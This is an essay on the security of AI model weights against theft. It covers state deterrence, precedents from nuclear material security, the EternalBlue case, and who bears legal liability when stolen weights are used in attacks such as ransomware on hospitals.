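Mazarr takes nearly the opposite view of hardening. He wants the United States to hide, disperse and defend its AI systems so that nobody could expect to gain from attacking them. He argues that peace in the Cold War rested on each side's confidence that its weapons would survive a first strike. In an earlier essay, he and two RAND colleagues argued that a standing threat to attack each other's AI projects would make both governments watch each other "with an intensity verging on paranoia".

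The underlying disagreement is about how AI will develop. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small and uneven steps, so that no single moment forces a rival to strike or lose. If so, a rival can tolerate a foreign lab with secured weights. Hendrycks and Khoja think that fully automated AI research could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one within months or years, in which case such a lab may frighten a rival into acting rashly. Nobody can settle this in advance, and Mazarr accepts that governments' beliefs will matter at least as much as the truth.

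Security at SL3 avoids most of the problem because a leading intelligence service could still spy on the lab. A host state that wants to go further could announce its plans early, explain which thieves it wants to stop and keep its largest computing sites visible. Mazarr also proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress and coordinate on dangers both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. That coordination could easily include keeping weights away from terrorists.

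### How would the rival prove its case?

A rival can most directly prove that a lab's weights are easy to steal by showing that it has already stolen them. But doing so confesses to espionage, and the host state will conclude, with some justice, that the rival is the problem. A theft by a leading intelligence service is also little evidence of poor security, since such a service could probably break into almost any lab. To show that criminals are a danger, the rival needs to point to a simple weakness, such as an unpatched server or an old password that still works.

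Even well-intentioned spying is hard to tell from preparation for theft. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold describes "a fine line" between watching a rival's progress and stealing its secrets to get ahead. The two are even harder to separate for weight security, because an agent who studies a lab's defences to see whether a gang could get through also learns how his own intelligence service could.

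The rival may also misjudge how secure a lab is. Arnold is mainly concerned with misjudging progress towards superintelligence, where a false alarm could lead to an unnecessary attack and a missed sign could let the other side win. He notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with its R1 model in January 2025, although the United States had been watching Chinese AI closely for years. A lab's internal defences are harder to observe than a finished product like R1, so intelligence services will probably make more mistakes about them, and a rival may pressure a secure lab or overlook an insecure one.

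Some evidence is less incriminating. If stolen files turn up on a criminal forum, the lab can compare them with its own. A former employee may describe how many people could copy the weights. The rival could also tell the lab about a flaw privately, perhaps through a neutral country, without explaining how it found out. The lab could then check the tip and fix the flaw without a public dispute. Private tips work best for flaws that can be fixed quickly, and work badly when the complaint is that the whole lab needs two years of expensive rebuilding.

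### Is the danger only a pretext?

Weak security is a very convenient accusation for a government that wants to slow down a foreign competitor, because nearly every lab falls short of some level on RAND's scale and a lab can't publish its defences to clear its name. Other governments will also remember Iraq, which the United States and Britain invaded in 2003 partly because of weapons stockpiles that nobody ever found.

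The remedy a rival demands is better evidence of its motives than the reasons it gives. If the rival is worried about thieves, it should be satisfied once the weights are safe, even if the lab keeps its lead. A demand that the lab delete the model, give up training new ones or hand over its technical plans goes well beyond securing the weights. A short pause could be reasonable while the lab repairs a serious security hole, provided it ends with the repair.

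A rival's motives are often mixed, but bad motives don't make a security flaw less serious. A host state that dismisses a correct warning because a competitor sent it makes its own hospitals less safe. But it may find the warning hard to accept in public. Wildeford and Delaney expect that an American government that negotiated under a Chinese threat of sabotage might look weak at home and seem to be giving in to blackmail. Similar political concerns could lead a host state to leave a lab badly protected because a rival had asked for better protection.

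### What help achieved in the former Soviet Union

The history of nuclear security is the best evidence on whether help works better than threats. When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, it left behind thousands of nuclear weapons and a lot of poorly guarded uranium and plutonium. The United States had spent four decades preparing for war with the Soviet Union, and now feared that someone would steal these weapons and materials.

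Congress decided to pay for the repairs through a law, sponsored by Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, that allowed the government to spend up to $400 million from the defence budget in the first year. American money and engineers then helped dismantle missiles, and related programmes paid for fences, detectors and better records of nuclear material. By the end of 1996 Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had sent all the Soviet warheads on their territory to Russia. Over two decades the programme deactivated more than 7,500 warheads. Harvard's Belfer Center later found Russia's nuclear security measures "drastically improved", although some weaknesses remained.

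It helped that the United States had plenty of its own plutonium and so had almost nothing to gain from stealing Russia's. In terms of the three outcomes, *V* was close to zero and *H* was enormous, so it was easy to believe that the United States wanted the material secured. A rival's offer to secure a leading lab's weights would be much harder to believe, because the weights are worth a great deal to the rival.

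The United States helped secure Russian nuclear material, but according to Corr (2005), in *Deterrence of Nuclear Terror*, it would not improve security at working weapons sites because Russia could use them to attack the United States. A state might hesitate for the same reason to help protect a foreign model that the host state's army was using.

Joint American and Russian work on securing nuclear material grew quickly in the 1990s and then stagnated. In the Nonproliferation Review (2005), Caitlin Talmadge argues that it worked best when officials set the goals and found the money, while scientists built trust with their Russian counterparts and ran the projects. She thinks it faltered mainly because bureaucrats in both countries took too much control. In the same issue, Cristina Chuen reports that disputes over liability, or who would pay if something went wrong, held up a wider international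 effort to eliminate nuclear material, even though Russia's partners had made this a priority. Speice's *Negligence and nuclear nonproliferation* also treats liability as a barrier to American help.

Defense One's *The US and Russia Should Never Have Stopped Cooperating* (2017) reports that the two countries had ended nearly all their cooperation against nuclear terrorism because of disputes over Ukraine, Syria and other matters. The Moscow Times' *U.S. and Russia Must Cooperate to Prevent Nuclear Terrorism* holds both sides responsible. The fences and detectors remained, but the Belfer Center thought the risk of theft was rising again. A similar break would weaken an AI lab's security sooner, because software defences need constant repair, whereas a fence lasts for decades.

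### The uranium in Kazakhstan

In 1993 American diplomats learned from Kazakh officials that a metal plant in Ust-Kamenogorsk held about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for perhaps two dozen bombs. A padlock secured the storeroom door. In the autumn of 1994 a team of 31 Americans spent several weeks packing the material, in an operation called Project Sapphire. The US Air Force then flew it out, and it went to a secure site in Tennessee. Kazakhstan received money and equipment in return.

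A similar operation removed 48.4 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for one simple bomb, from Yugoslavia. Corr puts its cost at about $7.5 million, including $5 million from a private organisation, the Nuclear Threat Initiative. Both operations were very cheap compared with the damage from a nuclear explosion.

Those removals went well largely because the owners were willing to give up the material. A lab wants to keep its model and may have copies in several places, so a foreign team can't solve the problem by taking the weights away. The nearest equivalent might be to pay a struggling lab to delete an old model that it no longer sells but still keeps on a neglected server. For a model in daily use, a state could offer the lab space in a better guarded data centre, if the lab trusted the data centre's owner.

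### Pakistan and the wrong thief

The United States has tried both pressure and help with Pakistan. In 1990 it cut off most aid because the president could no longer certify that Pakistan had no nuclear device. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998 anyway. Those sanctions targeted possession of a bomb rather than its security, so they are only indirect evidence here, but they show that a poor country may bear heavy pressure for something it considers vital.

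After the attacks of September 2001, the worry shifted to theft and disloyal insiders. Two senior Pakistani nuclear scientists had travelled to Afghanistan before the attacks to offer their expertise to Osama bin Laden, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Preventing a Nightmare Scenario*. American newspapers reported in 2007 that the United States had secretly spent almost $100 million helping Pakistan protect its arsenal. The money paid for training guards and for equipment such as helicopters and night-vision goggles. Pakistan took the help but would not show the Americans where it kept its weapons, so they could not tell how well some of the money had been spent. Pakistan was also wary of American locking devices, fearing they might contain a hidden switch to disable the bombs.

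An AI lab would have similar fears about security software from a rival's government. Published standards avoid this problem, because a lab can follow RAND's recommendations without giving outsiders access.

Pakistan seems to have feared the United States most. In May 2011 American commandos flew deep into the country without permission and killed bin Laden. Later that year The Atlantic reported that Pakistan had begun moving nuclear weapons on ordinary roads in lightly guarded vans to hide them from the United States. Pakistan's government rejected the report. If the report was right, Pakistan's fear of the United States had made the weapons easier for terrorists to steal. A lab that expects foreign sabotage could make the same mistake by hiding copies of its weights at many sites that a criminal gang can enter.

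### Should states be punished for negligence?

Some American writers wanted a tougher approach to countries that failed to guard their nuclear material. Corr proposed a "negligence doctrine", under which the United States would retaliate against a state that had failed to secure its material if terrorists set off a nuclear bomb and the material could be traced to that state. The threat would be aimed at governments because they have something to lose, while the terrorists might be out of reach or impossible to deter. Gallucci (2006), in *Averting Nuclear Catastrophe*, proposed a similar policy called "expanded deterrence", which would cover states that leak material by accident as well as those that hand it over. Decker (2011) is more cautious and would hold states accountable if they had knowingly let terrorists acquire it.

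American policy moved partly in this direction. In February 2008 Stephen Hadley, the national security adviser, said that the United States would hold any state "fully accountable" for supporting or enabling terrorists who sought weapons of mass destruction. Joe Biden, then a senator, had written in 2007 that states that wilfully neglected their duty to secure nuclear material should be held accountable too.

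There is a good argument for putting the pressure on governments, but it is weaker for AI than for nuclear weapons. The Wilson Center's *Deterring Nuclear Terrorism* explains that every route by which a terrorist group could get a nuclear weapon depends on some state's action or negligence. With AI, a gang can download an open-weight model or trick its way past a commercial model's safeguards, so a state that punishes careless labs closes only one of several routes.

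Levi (2008), in *Deterring State Sponsorship of Nuclear Terrorism*, gives the fullest case against the doctrine. He thinks it would fail at every stage:

- Before a theft, the threat adds little. Russia and Pakistan already had terrorists of their own to fear, and a bomb in Moscow or Islamabad would be worse for them than anything the United States was likely to do. Nobody would believe in an American military attack on Russia over lax security, and economic penalties would be much weaker.
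- The threat also discourages cooperation. Foreign experts who help to secure a site learn about the material there, and that knowledge could later help the United States trace a bomb to its source. A state that fears punishment has good reason to keep the experts out.
- If material goes missing, the government's best hope of escaping punishment is to keep quiet, just when other countries most need to join the search.
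- After an attack, the victim needs the negligent state's help to find out whether a second bomb is on its way.

Levi also considers a narrower threat, to punish only states that fail to report a theft. He rejects it because outsiders could rarely establish what officials had known, and because even this threat would make states more secretive.

His exception is North Korea, whose leaders he thought might deliberately pass nuclear material to terrorists if they did not fear retaliation. He wanted the United States to threaten them even though it could never be sure whether a transfer was intentional. A government that might deliberately give a dangerous model to a terrorist group would be a similar case, but the complaint would then be about the government's intentions, not the lab's security.

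Most of Levi's objections apply to weights, and the one about silence may apply more strongly. A gang can use a stolen model for months without showing anyone the files, so if a government hides the theft, there is a fair chance that nobody will ever trace the attacks to its lab. Early warning is also more useful for some stolen models than for stolen uranium, because the likely targets can repair their systems before an attack.

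No government has tested the negligence doctrine, because no terrorist group has set off a nuclear bomb. The success of Nunn-Lugar doesn't prove that threats would have failed in its place. But where countries improved their nuclear security with foreign help, they usually wanted the improvement themselves, and the doctrine's supporters have no comparable successes to cite.

Levi accepts some forms of pressure. He suggests that the United States could sell sensitive nuclear technology to Russia only if Russia met high security standards, and could attach similar conditions to arms sales to Pakistan. A state could similarly make its AI chip exports conditional on SL3. But Levi thinks the timing matters. Governments should press for better security while nothing is missing, and promise not to punish a state that reports a loss.

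Such a promise is fully effective only if every country that might become a victim makes it. In Levi's example, if the United States promised not to punish Russia over lost material but France did not, Russia would still have a reason to keep silent. The European Union already has a similar problem. It expects AI companies to report stolen weights within days and can also fine them for poor security, so a lab that reports a theft may be providing evidence against itself. The Commission could reduce that worry by announcing that it will treat a prompt report as a reason for leniency.

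## Who is responsible when stolen weights cause harm?

A promise of leniency may persuade a lab or a government to report a theft, but it doesn't compensate the people whom the thief goes on to harm. They will ask who is responsible, and the question has at least four meanings:

- Criminal guilt falls on a person who broke a criminal law, usually on purpose, and a state may punish that person.
- Civil liability is a duty to pay for harm. Carelessness is often enough, and under some rules even a careful defendant has to pay.
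- State responsibility arises when a state breaches an international obligation. The state then owes reparation to the states it has injured.
- Moral blame depends on what someone knew and could have done. It needs no court, and people can deserve it even if nothing goes wrong.

The thief commits a crime by copying the weights, even if nobody runs them. If he sells them to a gang that uses them to attack a hospital, the gang is guilty of the attack, and the thief may share the guilt if he knew what the buyers planned. Guarding the weights badly is usually not a crime, but the developer may have to pay compensation. The lab's host state is responsible only if it failed to supervise the lab properly, and a state that sheltered the thief is responsible only if it wrongly let criminals work from its territory.

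Moral blame doesn't match any of these exactly. If two labs both leave an old password active and a gang steals from only one of them, only that lab will face a lawsuit, although both were equally careless. One party's blame also doesn't reduce another's. The gang may be fully to blame for attacking a hospital, but the lab was still just as careless.

### The exploit that the NSA lost

EternalBlue was an exploit for a flaw in Windows that let an attacker take over a computer across a network without the user clicking on anything. The US National Security Agency (NSA) built it and reportedly used it for more than five years. On 14 April 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it online. Nobody has publicly established who they were or how they got it. Microsoft had released a fix a month earlier, reportedly after a warning from the NSA, but many organisations had not installed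 it.

On 12 May a program called WannaCry began to spread using EternalBlue, encrypting files and demanding a ransom. It locked more than 200,000 computers worldwide, according to Fortune (2017). Some British hospitals had to shut down, eWeek reported at the time. The health service in England cancelled about 19,000 appointments, and the British government later put the cost at £92 million. A study of hospital records found no rise in deaths.

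NotPetya did far more damage. On 27 June attackers hid it in an update to Ukrainian accounting software. It then spread to companies around the world through EternalBlue, stolen passwords and other methods. It looked like ransomware, but victims couldn't recover their files even if they paid. The White House estimated the total damage at $10 billion. The shipping company Maersk lost up to $300 million, and the drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion from its insurers.

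Governments blamed the attackers who had used the exploit. The United States and Britain attributed WannaCry to North Korea in December 2017 and NotPetya to the Russian military two months later. American prosecutors charged a North Korean programmer in 2018 and six Russian military intelligence officers in 2020, but none of them is known to have stood trial. The US Treasury and the European Union also imposed sanctions over both attacks.

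Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, sharply criticized the NSA in a blog post quoted in Techdirt's *Microsoft Is PISSED OFF At The NSA Over WannaCry Attack* (2017). He compared the leak of the agency's exploit to the theft of Tomahawk missiles from the American military, and he wanted governments to report software flaws to the makers instead of storing them. Vladimir Putin cited Microsoft's criticism and said that American intelligence services were the source of the WannaCry virus. The state newspaper China Daily wrote that the United States should take some of the blame. Six weeks after Putin spoke, the Russian military used the same exploit in the NotPetya attack.

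*Don't Blame NSA for WannaCry*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that the NSA was actively using a small number of very valuable software flaws, as a spy agency sometimes must, rather than hoarding them. On this view, Smith was asking the United States to give up Tomahawk missiles because somebody had stolen one. That is a fair reply to the charge that the NSA should never have had the exploit, but it doesn't address the charge that matters for a lab, which is that the NSA guarded the exploit badly.

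Nobody is publicly known to have received compensation from the United States for either attack. American law makes such claims very difficult. People can sue the government for negligence only where Congress has allowed it, and Congress excluded claims that arise in a foreign country. In 2004 the Supreme Court applied this exclusion to every injury suffered abroad, even if the careless act took place in the United States. A British hospital therefore couldn't sue over careless storage in Maryland. American victims would face a different exclusion, which protects official decisions that involve policy judgement, such as whether to keep a software flaw secret.

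Merck did get money from its insurers. They had refused to pay for much of the loss, arguing that the policies' exclusion for acts of war applied. A New Jersey appeals court rejected that argument in 2023, and the parties settled in January 2024.

Other countries had a stronger case against the United States over EternalBlue than they would have against a careless lab's host state in one respect, because the NSA is part of the government and its conduct was the state's own. Even so, no government seems to have made a formal claim. Their silence doesn't prove they thought the United States owed nothing, since its allies had political reasons to keep quiet and many states collect exploits themselves. But a state seeking compensation for stolen weights can't cite EternalBlue as a case where the careless owner paid.

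Stolen weights could also be harder to defend against than EternalBlue, which exploited a flaw that Microsoft could patch. No single patch would protect against a model that finds new flaws.

### When does a company pay for a criminal's act?

Courts are often reluctant to make a business pay for what a thief does with its property. Florida Legal Blog (2010) describes the case of a man injured in a crash with a car stolen from a dealer, King Motor. His expert thought that better security would have prevented the theft, but the courts ruled for the dealer without a trial.

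Another Florida case turned out differently because the stolen thing was much more dangerous. In autumn 2001, somebody mailed letters containing anthrax to people in Florida, New York and Washington. Robert Stevens, a photo editor in Florida, inhaled the spores and died. His widow sued the US government and Battelle, a private research institute, alleging that the anthrax came from an army laboratory in Maryland, where samples had been missing as early as 1992, or from a facility that laboratory had supplied. The government replied that it had no duty to protect a stranger from an unknown criminal.

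In *United States of America, Et Al. v. Maureen Stevens, Etc*, Justice Anstead (2008) rejected that argument for Florida's Supreme Court. The court held that a laboratory handling such material owes the public reasonable care to keep it out of the wrong hands, and that riskier material requires more care. Because the defendants had chosen to work with anthrax, the court treated the alleged poor security as creating a new danger rather than as a failure to help. It decided only that the widow could bring her claim, and she would still have had to prove carelessness and causation. *Government Settles Anthrax Suit for $2.5 million* (Wiser, Gordon and Engelberg, 2011) reports that the government paid that sum in 2011 to settle the case while denying negligence.

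A lab that trains a dangerous model has likewise chosen to create a danger. But anthrax can kill anyone who touches or inhales it, while model weights do nothing until somebody runs them. A dissenting judge drew a similar distinction in *Herndon v. Shands Teaching Hospital and Clinics, Inc*, a later Florida case about drugs from a hospital. He objected that the drugs, unlike anthrax, could cause harm only if somebody injected them. The majority relied on the anthrax ruling anyway, which helps the case of someone harmed by stolen weights.

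Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 American law article, that negligence law already covers stolen weights. He imagines an insider who steals a badly guarded model and uses it to kill many people. Products liability, the set of rules for defective goods, wouldn't apply because the lab never sold or distributed the model, but negligence would. Courts sometimes excuse a negligent defendant when a third party commits the crime, but they often decline to when the stolen thing is dangerous and the harm is both severe and highly foreseeable.

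Ramakrishnan also co-wrote RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (2024), so the two works are not independent. The RAND report warns that developers who don't follow the industry's leading safety practices increase their exposure to liability. It also says American states will probably differ on how far a developer is liable for misuse by others. The American Law Institute is working on principles for physical harm caused by AI, according to The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*. Judges often follow the institute's summaries of the law, so its work may make the law clearer.

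What counts as reasonable care? Many American lawyers start from a formula that Judge Learned Hand gave in 1947. In its modern form, a defendant is negligent if it skips a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it would prevent:

*B* < Δ*P* × *L*

Here *B* is the cost of the precaution, Δ*P* is the reduction in the probability of harm, and *L* is the size of the harm. Suppose a lab could spend $20 million a year to reduce the yearly chance of a theft and a later attack from 10 percent to 7 percent, and the attack would cause $2 billion in damage. The precaution would prevent $60 million of expected harm a year, so a lab that skipped it would be negligent. If the precaution cost $200 million a year, the lab could reasonably skip it. These figures are invented, and a jury would seldom have reliable estimates.

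A lab can't defeat a negligence claim simply by showing that its competitors' security is no better. In 1932 Judge Learned Hand found the owners of two tugboats at fault for losing barges in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Most tug companies didn't supply radios, but Hand thought a whole industry might be too slow to adopt new equipment. A negligence claim would probably still fail if the thief was a leading intelligence agency, because perhaps no lab yet knows how to stop one.

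### Should a careful lab have to pay too?

Strict liability would make the lab pay for the harm no matter how careful it had been. American courts already apply it to some unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives.

In the example above, a lab that takes the $20 million precaution still leaves a 7 percent chance of a $2 billion loss, or $140 million of expected harm a year. Victims bear that loss under a negligence rule, but strict liability shifts it to the lab, which gives the lab a reason to consider keeping the model on fewer servers or not keeping it at all. Strict liability also spares victims from having to prove that the lab was careless, which is hard when its defences are secret.

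Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, defends strict liability in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. A reader commented below the essay that the worst disasters are too big for any company to pay for, so liability might discourage only the smaller ones. Weil's answer is that when a model causes limited harm in a way that could easily have led to a catastrophe, a court would add punitive damages for the larger risk, and the company would pay them while it still exists.

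Ramakrishnan opposes strict liability mainly because a general-purpose model brings the public many benefits that its developer can't charge for. A developer that pays for all the harm but collects only some of the benefit will hold back useful abilities. He also points out that courts have generally refused to apply strict liability to companies that sell dangerous things, as opposed to the people who use them. Under the usual legal test, an activity stops counting as abnormally dangerous once it becomes common, and developing dangerous models may soon be common.

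The first objection is persuasive when customers misuse a model, because the developer could protect itself only by refusing useful requests. It is much weaker for theft, because a lab can secure its weights without withholding the model from customers, and only the thieves benefit from a stolen copy.

Ramakrishnan also objects that strict liability may give a lab less reason to be careful if it can't afford the damages, and this objection applies fully to theft. Suppose the lab in the example has only $500 million. Under strict liability it can't lose more than that, so the precaution costs $20 million but saves an expected $15 million (3 percent of $500 million), and the lab has no financial reason to take it. Under a negligence rule, a lab that takes the precaution owes nothing after a theft, so spending $20 million avoids an expected loss of $50 million (10 percent of $500 million).

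### Deciding in advance who pays

Governments have dealt with similar problems by treaty. Under the 1963 Vienna Convention on Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage, the operator of a nuclear plant is liable without proof of fault, and victims don't have to work out which of its suppliers made a mistake. The operator must carry insurance or other financial security. The host state may cap the operator's liability, and must cover the shortfall if that security isn't enough to pay claims up to the cap.

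The operator stays liable for stolen material. Victims normally have ten years from the accident to sue, but under the original text their claim expires no later than 20 years after the theft. The operator doesn't have to pay for damage caused directly by war or insurrection, but it does have to pay for damage caused by an ordinary crime. It can try to recover the money from anyone who caused the damage on purpose.

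If AI labs were strictly liable, as nuclear operators are, victims wouldn't have to prove that a lab had been careless. Compulsory insurance would make it more likely that the lab could pay, and insurers might inspect a lab before covering it. But a low cap on liability would leave most victims of a large attack with little. In 1997 governments raised the lowest cap normally allowed under the Vienna Convention to roughly $400 million, which is 4 percent of the White House's estimate of the damage from the NotPetya cyberattack. Victims may also be unable to tell which lab to sue, because scientists can often trace nuclear material by its composition, but a hacked hospital may contain no trace of the model behind the attack.

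The 1972 Space Liability Convention makes a state that launches an object into space liable for any damage the object causes on the ground, regardless of fault and even if a private company owns the object. On 24 January 1978 Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite powered by a nuclear reactor, broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris. Canada spent about C$14 million on the search and clean-up and claimed just over C$6 million. In 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million, without accepting liability.

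Canada recovered less than a quarter of what it had spent, even though it didn't have to show that the Soviet Union had been careless and there was no doubt about whose satellite it was. A similar rule for weights, requiring no proof of carelessness, would give host states a strong reason to inspect their labs, but they may be unwilling to guarantee the security of private companies against every thief.

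Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, compares three policies for harm done by AI agents. The stick is ordinary liability. The carrot protects companies from lawsuits if they accept measures such as outside audits, and the net pays victims quickly without deciding who was at fault. The carrot fits stolen weights badly because victims abroad would lose their claims under a bargain between the lab and its own government. A fund paid for by all labs has a big advantage for victims, who wouldn't have to prove whose model the attacker used. But if every lab contributed the same amount, a careless one would save money at the others' expense, so the fund could charge a lab at SL2 more than one at SL3.

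### A gang in C, a lab in A and hospitals in D

Suppose that no such scheme exists. A gang based in country C steals a model's weights from a lab in country A, which has reached only SL2. The gang uses the model to break into hospitals in country D, encrypts their records and demands a ransom. Doctors postpone operations, and a patient dies. D and its citizens could bring these claims:

| Claim | What they must prove | Need to prove use of the stolen model? | Most likely obstacle |
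|---|---|---|---|
| D prosecutes the gang | The accused carried out the attack | No | C won't hand them over |
| Hospitals and patients sue the gang | The same, to a lower standard | No | Nobody can find the money |
| Hospitals and patients sue the lab | Careless security led to their injury | Yes | Linking the attack to the model |
| Patients sue A | A's own negligence led to their injury | Yes | A's immunity from lawsuits |
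| D claims reparation from A | A failed in its due diligence, which led to the harm | Yes | Unsettled law and no court |
| D claims reparation from C | C knew about the gang and didn't act, or directed it | No | Evidence of what C knew |

Even if C hands the gang over, D may not be able to convict anyone of killing the patient. In September 2020 ransomware disabled much of a university hospital in Düsseldorf, and an ambulance had to take a seriously ill woman to another city, where she died. German prosecutors investigated a possible negligent homicide but couldn't show that the delay had caused her death. Suing the gang for money is usually hopeless, although police sometimes seize part of a ransom. In 2021 American investigators recovered about $2.3 million of the ransom that Colonial Pipeline, a fuel company, had paid.

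The lab has money and a known address, so the patients' lawyers will probably look there first. They have to establish four things:

1. The gang got in because the lab had skipped a reasonable precaution.
2. The gang used this model in the attack.
3. The attack wouldn't have succeeded without it.
4. The attack injured the patient.

Small doubts about each of these add up quickly. If each is 80 percent likely and they are independent, the chance that all four are true is only 41 percent. But courts usually consider the elements of a claim one at a time, so the patients might still win.

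The best evidence of the model's use would be on the gang's computers. If police find a copy of the weights there, the lab can compare it with the original. The two will usually be similar enough to recognise, even if the gang has trained its copy further. Records on the same machines might show that the gang used the model to plan the attack. Without those computers, the lawyers have little evidence, since the lab has no record of what the gang asked its private copy to do.

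Gomes suggests watermarks, hidden patterns that link a model's output to its source. These may not work after a theft, because many text watermarks rely on the software that runs the model to slightly change how each word is picked, and a thief can run the weights on software that skips this step.

American courts sometimes ask for less proof of causation when a defendant was clearly careless. Ramakrishnan cites a 1998 ruling that if a careless act made a certain kind of accident more likely and that kind of accident then happened, a jury may conclude that the carelessness caused it. This would help the patients show that the gang got in because of the lab's poor security, but it would be less useful for showing that the gang used this model and not another one.

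If the gang could have downloaded an equally capable open-weight model, the lab will argue that the attack would have happened anyway. The lab will also blame the hospitals if they had left their systems unpatched, as many victims of WannaCry had for two months. Patients are also in a better position than the hospitals because American negligence law protects people against physical injury but seldom covers purely financial losses.

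The patients also have to find a court. In 1984, gas from a plant run by an American company's Indian subsidiary killed thousands of people in Bhopal, and American judges sent the victims' lawsuits to India. Patients who sue at home in D may need a court in A to enforce the judgment. If they win in the United States, some states' rules would let them collect the gang's share of the damages from the lab as well, because the lab's fault was failing to guard against criminals.

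The patients' claim against A will probably fail sooner. If A is the United States, their claim faces the same exclusion for injuries abroad that protected the government after WannaCry. In D's courts, A can usually rely on state immunity. Some countries allow lawsuits against foreign states over injuries on their territory, but often only if the foreign state also acted there, and A's failure to supervise the lab happened in A.

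D's government can take up its citizens' case and claim that A breached its duty of due diligence, as the United States did against Britain over the *Alabama*. D would also have to prove the link between the stolen model and the attack. Druzin and colleagues would also derive a duty to regulate AI from the right to life, but D would still have to prove causation if A breached that duty. The International Court of Justice could hear the case only if both states had accepted its jurisdiction.

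D's claim against C is probably the simplest in law. If C knew that the gang was attacking hospitals from its territory and could have stopped it, D can make its claim without mentioning AI. If C's officials directed the attack, it counts as C's own. D can strengthen its case by sending C the gang's names and addresses and recording what C does about them. Some governments would still deny that due diligence is binding in cyberspace, and C may refuse to go to court. D might then have to settle for criminal charges and sanctions, like the governments that blamed North Korea and Russia in 2017 and 2018.

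### What if D had stolen the weights first?

Now suppose D's intelligence service had secretly copied the weights a year earlier, and the gang took them from D's server. D still blames the lab for its weak security.

D's claim against A would probably fail on causation. If A's duty was to make the lab reach SL3, meeting it would have kept out the gang but not D's spies, who could still have stolen the weights and then lost them. D would have a better argument if its spies had used a weakness that any criminal could have found. Even then, D's own theft and careless storage would be more direct causes of the harm.

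A might also argue that D forfeited its claim by behaving badly itself, which lawyers call the "clean hands" doctrine. The International Court of Justice has never accepted the doctrine as a general rule of international law, and the International Law Commission left it out of its 2001 articles on state responsibility. Under Article 39, however, a state's wilful or negligent contribution to its own injury affects the reparation it can get. The Space Liability Convention has a comparable rule for gross negligence by the claimant state. D therefore wouldn't automatically lose its claim, but its share of the fault could leave it very little to recover. D might also deny that it broke the law, because states disagree about whether peacetime spying is unlawful.

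The patients didn't steal anything, so their government's conduct shouldn't count against their lawsuit. They would still have trouble blaming the lab for a leak from D's server, and might do better to sue D if D's law allows it. If the gang also attacked hospitals in a fourth country, that country could claim against D. The spies are part of D's government, so their failure to guard the copy is D's own conduct, just as the loss of EternalBlue was the United States' own conduct.

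D might insist that its own copy was safe and that the gang robbed the lab separately. If that is true, D's spying didn't cause the harm and its claim still stands, but it is hard to prove. A lab can mark each of its copies with tiny changes to the weights, and the mark shows which copy the gang's version came from. If D's spies stole that same copy, their version has the same mark, so the lab can't tell from the mark whether the gang took the weights from the lab or from D. To clear itself, D would have to admit its own theft and show investigators how it guarded the stolen copy.

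If D knows it has lost the weights, it should warn the lab and the likely targets at once, as the NSA reportedly warned Microsoft. D has less incentive to give a warning than the NSA had, because it would be admitting to a theft as well as a leak.
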